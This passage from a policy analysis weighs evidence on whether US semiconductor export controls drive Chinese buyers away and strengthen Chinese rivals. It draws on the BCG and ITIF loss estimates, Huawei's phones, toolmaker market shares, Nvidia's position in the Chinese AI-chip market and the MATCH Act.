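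Sales within China are a closer test of the study's numbers. BCG's first scenario has US companies losing more than half of their business with Chinese device makers. By SIA's broader count, US companies supplied a little over half of the Chinese market in 2017 and 50.7% in 2024, with no sign of a collapse. But that count includes sales to foreign brands, and steady sales to them could hide lost sales to Chinese brands.

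### How others used the figures

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated BCG's estimate that decoupling would cost $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. The Chamber's fact sheet presented this as the result if US chip sales to China "drop to zero", and separately put those sales at $70.5 billion in 2019. BCG had started from $49 billion and added other losses, but a reader of the fact sheet might assume that the $70.5 billion makes up most of the $83 billion.

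The 2024 Stimson Center article attributes the estimate of $83 billion and 124,000 jobs to the "U.S. Chamber of Commerce in China" and doesn't mention BCG. Someone who reads all three publications could easily mistake their figures for separate estimates.

In November 2025, ITIF made a new estimate that US chipmakers would lose $77 billion in the first year after a complete break with China. It multiplied a Chinese market of $151 billion by the 50.7% that US companies supplied. The $151 billion is based on the doubtful 24% share for China in SIA's factbook. With the factbook's other figure, 29%, the loss would be $94 billion.

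ITIF then divided the lost sales among other countries' companies according to their existing market shares for each product, which it took from a later report by BCG and SIA. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and mainland Chinese ones only $9 billion. Like BCG, ITIF assumed that foreign suppliers could still sell to China, and it explicitly set aside the foreign direct product rule to do so.

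ITIF estimated the lost research spending at about $14 billion by multiplying the lost revenue by 17.7%, the share of revenue that US companies spend on research. It cites BCG's estimate of $12 billion as corroboration. But BCG also assumed that research falls roughly in line with revenue, so the agreement is weak evidence that companies would make the cuts.

ITIF's model also has no downward spiral. After a complete break with China, the US share of world sales is 38% in the fifth year and 40% in the tenth, compared with 48% without a break. The share recovers slightly because ITIF assumed that growth in the world market would outpace the lost sales to China, and did not make research cuts cause further losses. The growth forecasts soon went out of date, as US companies had already passed by 2025 the $396 billion that ITIF expected them to earn in the fifth year without a break.

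The two models differ most on the Entity List. ITIF assumed that listing specific Chinese companies would cost US chipmakers 10% of their Chinese revenue, or about $8 billion in 2024. In BCG's first scenario, also based on the Entity List, US chipmakers' sales to Chinese device makers fall by 55%, mainly because customers who could still legally buy American chips stop doing so.

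## Whether controls drive Chinese buyers away and build up Chinese rivals

Chinese companies have replaced many American chips and tools since 2019, in some cases before any rule forced them to. It is much less certain that this has made China's chip industry stronger than it would otherwise be.

Neuffer's argument combines several claims. The first, that customers barred by US rules from buying American products must find other suppliers, is almost true by definition, although some barred companies smuggle, use stockpiles or go without. Neuffer also claimed that customers who may still buy American products switch as a precaution. BCG assumed this in its model, and testing it requires evidence about companies that no rule covers. The claim that lost American sales strengthen Chinese suppliers is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe how those suppliers would have done without controls.

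### Design-out and design-around

In CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, trade specialist William Reinsch distinguishes design-out, such as replacing an American radio chip with a similar Japanese one, from design-around. In a design-around, the buyer gets the same result with a different technical approach and no longer needs that kind of part.

Reinsch takes his examples from packaging, the step in which a factory connects and encloses finished chips. A company can stack several less advanced chips to get performance close to that of one cutting-edge chip, without owning the machines needed to make a cutting-edge chip. In 2022, Huawei began exploring such stacks, and the memory chipmaker YMTC used advanced packaging to produce a cutting-edge chip.

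A customer that has designed an American part out of its product can buy it again if Washington lifts the control, but it has less reason to if it has rebuilt the product around a different technology.

### Huawei's phones

Four months after its May 2019 listing, Huawei launched the Mate 30, which contained no American parts, according to a teardown The Wall Street Journal reported that December. Audio chips from the Dutch company NXP had replaced those from the American company Cirrus Logic. Huawei's own design arm, HiSilicon, supplied power amplifiers of a kind Huawei used to buy from the American companies Qorvo and Skyworks. The 2019 rule still let US companies sell Huawei some chips they made abroad, so part of this switch may have been a precaution.

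HiSilicon had also designed the phone's main processor, which TSMC made in Taiwan. The 2020 rules stopped TSMC from making more. Huawei then bought processors from Qualcomm, which had a US licence to sell it chips without 5G. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with a HiSilicon processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

SMIC made that processor on a 7-nanometre process (a smaller number means a more advanced process). SMIC lacked the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns because Washington had persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export licence in 2019, as Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Instead, it used older machines and exposed the same layer several times. The Mate 60 Pro therefore involved both designing out Qualcomm's chip and designing around the missing machines.

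ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* cites an estimate that Huawei's new processor would cost Qualcomm $11.8 billion in sales in 2024. That would have been about a third of Qualcomm's revenue, but its revenue rose from $35.8 billion in its 2023 financial year to $39.0 billion in the next. The estimate is also a poor measure of what the controls cost, because Qualcomm had largely gained those sales through the controls. Huawei's best phones had used HiSilicon processors before 2020, and Huawei turned to Qualcomm because the controls had cut it off from TSMC, which made them.

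In 2019, HiSilicon and third-country suppliers such as NXP gained. By 2023, the companies gaining were mostly Chinese, and SMIC gained business from TSMC. Huawei's Pura 70 phones had 33 components from China and five from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, though this count doesn't measure each component's value.

Huawei fell behind for years. TSMC made Huawei's 2020 flagship processor on a 5-nanometre process, which was more advanced than what SMIC could offer three years later. Without the controls, Huawei's chip design unit, HiSilicon, would probably have had better chips, and SMIC would have lacked one of its most important customers.

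### Toolmakers

The evidence on toolmakers is more complete and fits Neuffer's argument less well. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value in 2023, by Allen's count. Their share of the Chinese market was 9.6%, though the research firm Bernstein estimates 15%. The three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are estimates). ASML and the two leading Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

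Allen thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese factories bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still putting the machines they had into use.

The same fear made some customers look for replacements. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites, and YMTC formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. This is good evidence that some companies switch suppliers as a precaution, although the industry's sales figures show that for several years stockpiling more than made up for the lost sales.

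In some products, Chinese companies did take market share from US companies. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 they gained eight percentage points of the world market for machines that polish wafers flat, while US companies lost seven. The Chinese share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the October 2022 controls. But these machines are simpler than most chipmaking tools, and US companies still had 60% of the market. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) reports that the Chinese share was 12.6% by 2025, compared with 0.2% in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns.

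Chinese toolmakers have gone further in their home market. 凤凰网's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026) gives these figures from the research firm MIR:

| Type of tool | Chinese makers' share of the market in China, 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools for making circuits on wafers | 10% | 21% |
| Etching | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% |
| Assembly and testing | 19% | 36% |

Chinese tools have a higher share when counted by installed machines, about 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, as Wang (2026) reported in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Controls are only part of the reason. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, also points to a worldwide shortage of tools, which has led more Chinese factories to buy from local suppliers.

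At first, third-country toolmakers also gained from the controls. A congressional investigation described in California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry* found that these toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies grew by nearly 50% between 2022 and 2024, while the share of US toolmakers' revenue from such companies shrank. The investigation's report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, adds that companies substituting for restricted ones could still receive US tools until Washington restricted them too. US toolmakers' lost business with restricted companies may therefore overstate their total losses in China.

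Then sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, although the Chinese market was about the same size in 2025 as in 2024. In early 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials' quarterly revenue from China was about a fifth higher than a year before, and that of KLA, also American, was about 3% higher. Japan has had its own controls since 2023, which may explain some of the difference. But if Chinese buyers were mainly trying to escape American suppliers, the American companies should have lost sales first.

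The controls also moved production out of the United States, so American factory workers can lose jobs even when American companies keep their Chinese sales. In 2016 the big three US toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times US equipment exports to China, and by 2024 they were 3.1 times as large. Allen's industry sources said that companies first moved production to avoid rules that covered only goods shipped from the US. More recently, Chinese customers have required suppliers to ship from elsewhere and to keep US citizens out of their supply chains.

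Allen argues that the controls had more effect on where toolmakers sell than on how much they sell. If China cannot make the most advanced chips, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea will make them and buy the tools. ASML's finance chief told analysts that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, whichever country makes them. Sales to other countries can replace some of a toolmaker's lost Chinese sales, but they don't help a chip designer whose Chinese customer has switched to a Japanese part.

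### The case for tighter allied controls

Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of aggressive controls and few of the benefits. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, draws a similar lesson from the sales that American companies lose to companies in allied countries. He would suspend the allies' exemptions from US extraterritorial rules until their controls match those of the US.

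The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, follows this approach. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls on immersion lithography machines and on support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

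The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. In December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and unilateral, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. The bill is meant to make the controls less unilateral, but Washington would be acting alone in imposing it.

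If allies matched the US rules, ASML and Tokyo Electron could no longer take orders that American companies must refuse. Chinese toolmakers would be the only legal suppliers of the restricted machines, so the effect would depend on whether they could build them. In lithography they are still far behind. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, says that China's new immersion machines are not ready for production and that foreign servicing is helping the country catch up. A joint ban in lithography could hold China back for years. In etching, where Chinese makers already have 37% of their home market, a joint ban might mostly bring them new customers.

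### AI chips in 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to the research firm IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

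Nvidia's decline in China fits Neuffer's warning about lost markets well, but Beijing also contributed to it. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that comply with US rules, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Lifting the US controls would therefore not restore Nvidia's old position unless Beijing also changed its policy.

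Unit counts also make the two sides look closer in computing power than they are. Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, as Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Huawei's shipments are also an unreliable guide to what Chinese factories can make, because some of its supply came from abroad. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* reports that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chip parts for its AI processors, enough for a million processors at two parts each.

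### Did the controls speed China up?

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before the main US controls. Neuffer's 2018 testimony for the Semiconductor Industry Association describes June 2014 guidelines that aimed to raise Chinese suppliers' share of the home market from under 20% to at least 70% by 2025. A 2015 roadmap set separate targets for chipmaking tools. Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them without any US controls on those machines.

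But a government target does not make companies buy Chinese chips. China's device makers normally prefer the best chips available, wherever they are made, according to an article in American Affairs. After Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018, device makers had a commercial reason to want Chinese suppliers, as Beijing did. This is the best argument that the controls sped up the shift to Chinese suppliers, and YMTC's campaign is an example of it.

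Reinsch wrote that the controls "no doubt accelerated" China's efforts. Chinese industry insiders told Yicai Global in November 2026 that US-led restrictions had hastened the growth of local toolmakers. Allen agrees that the controls made China want its own tools more, but doubts that this sped up its progress. Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. From 2022, Chinese toolmakers also lost legal access to American parts and expertise. Allen concedes that the slowdown could have another cause, since the rush to stockpile foreign machines may have reduced demand for Chinese ones.

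The two sides also disagree about whether selling more to China would slow its chip industry. ITIF argues that each dollar American companies earn there is a dollar Chinese rivals don't get, and that American companies also learn from their customers' feedback. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, replies in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Chinese companies would stockpile American products, reverse-engineer what they could, and continue replacing them. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*.

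ITIF's point that US sales take business from Chinese rivals holds where a Chinese company could have filled the order. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it can make, an extra Nvidia sale gives China more computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. Government subsidies weaken the point further, because they can let a company keep investing after it loses a sale.

Extra sales do not automatically make Chinese companies profitable. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise. Yicai's sources described price wars in a market with dozens of similar companies. For now, Chinese toolmakers are gaining customers faster than the profits that could fund research.

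In the September CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership. He favors combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Controls can both delay and accelerate China's progress, since a company can fall behind when it loses its foreign supplier and later benefit from having built a replacement.

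How much this matters for AI can be seen in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026. It projects how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than is available to Chinese companies:

| US policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, deal-making approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

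Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether Chinese output grows quickly or slowly. But if strict enforcement itself caused the rapid growth, and output would have grown slowly under the looser policy, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead before then. Rhodium estimates that the lead in 2027 would be twelvefold under strict enforcement and sevenfold under the looser policy.

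### How to tell acceleration from growth that was coming anyway

A rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market can't settle the dispute, because both sides expected it. A better test would compare similar tools, some under US controls and some not. If the Chinese share rose from 10% to 25% for the controlled tools and from 10% to 20% for the others, the extra five percentage points would be a rough estimate of what the controls added.

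The tools being compared would have to be about equally hard to make. Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein analysis in which technical difficulty and market conditions predicted China's progress better than controls did. Even a careful comparison might understate the effect of controls, since chipmakers that fear future controls may also replace tools they can still buy freely.

Purchase records from Chinese device makers that are not on the Entity List would be the most useful evidence on precautionary switching. If these companies dropped American chips soon after new listings, and faster than similar companies in other countries, that would support Neuffer. If they dropped Japanese and European chips just as fast, Beijing's industrial policy or better Chinese products would be the likelier cause. The New York Fed study found that American suppliers had fewer ties with unlisted Chinese companies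 after a listing, but the suppliers could have ended those ties themselves out of caution.

Testing whether Chinese rivals became stronger also requires measures of quality, such as how many usable chips a factory gets from each wafer and how fast those chips run. A Chinese toolmaker can double its sales because its customers have no legal alternative, yet still fall further behind Applied Materials in quality.
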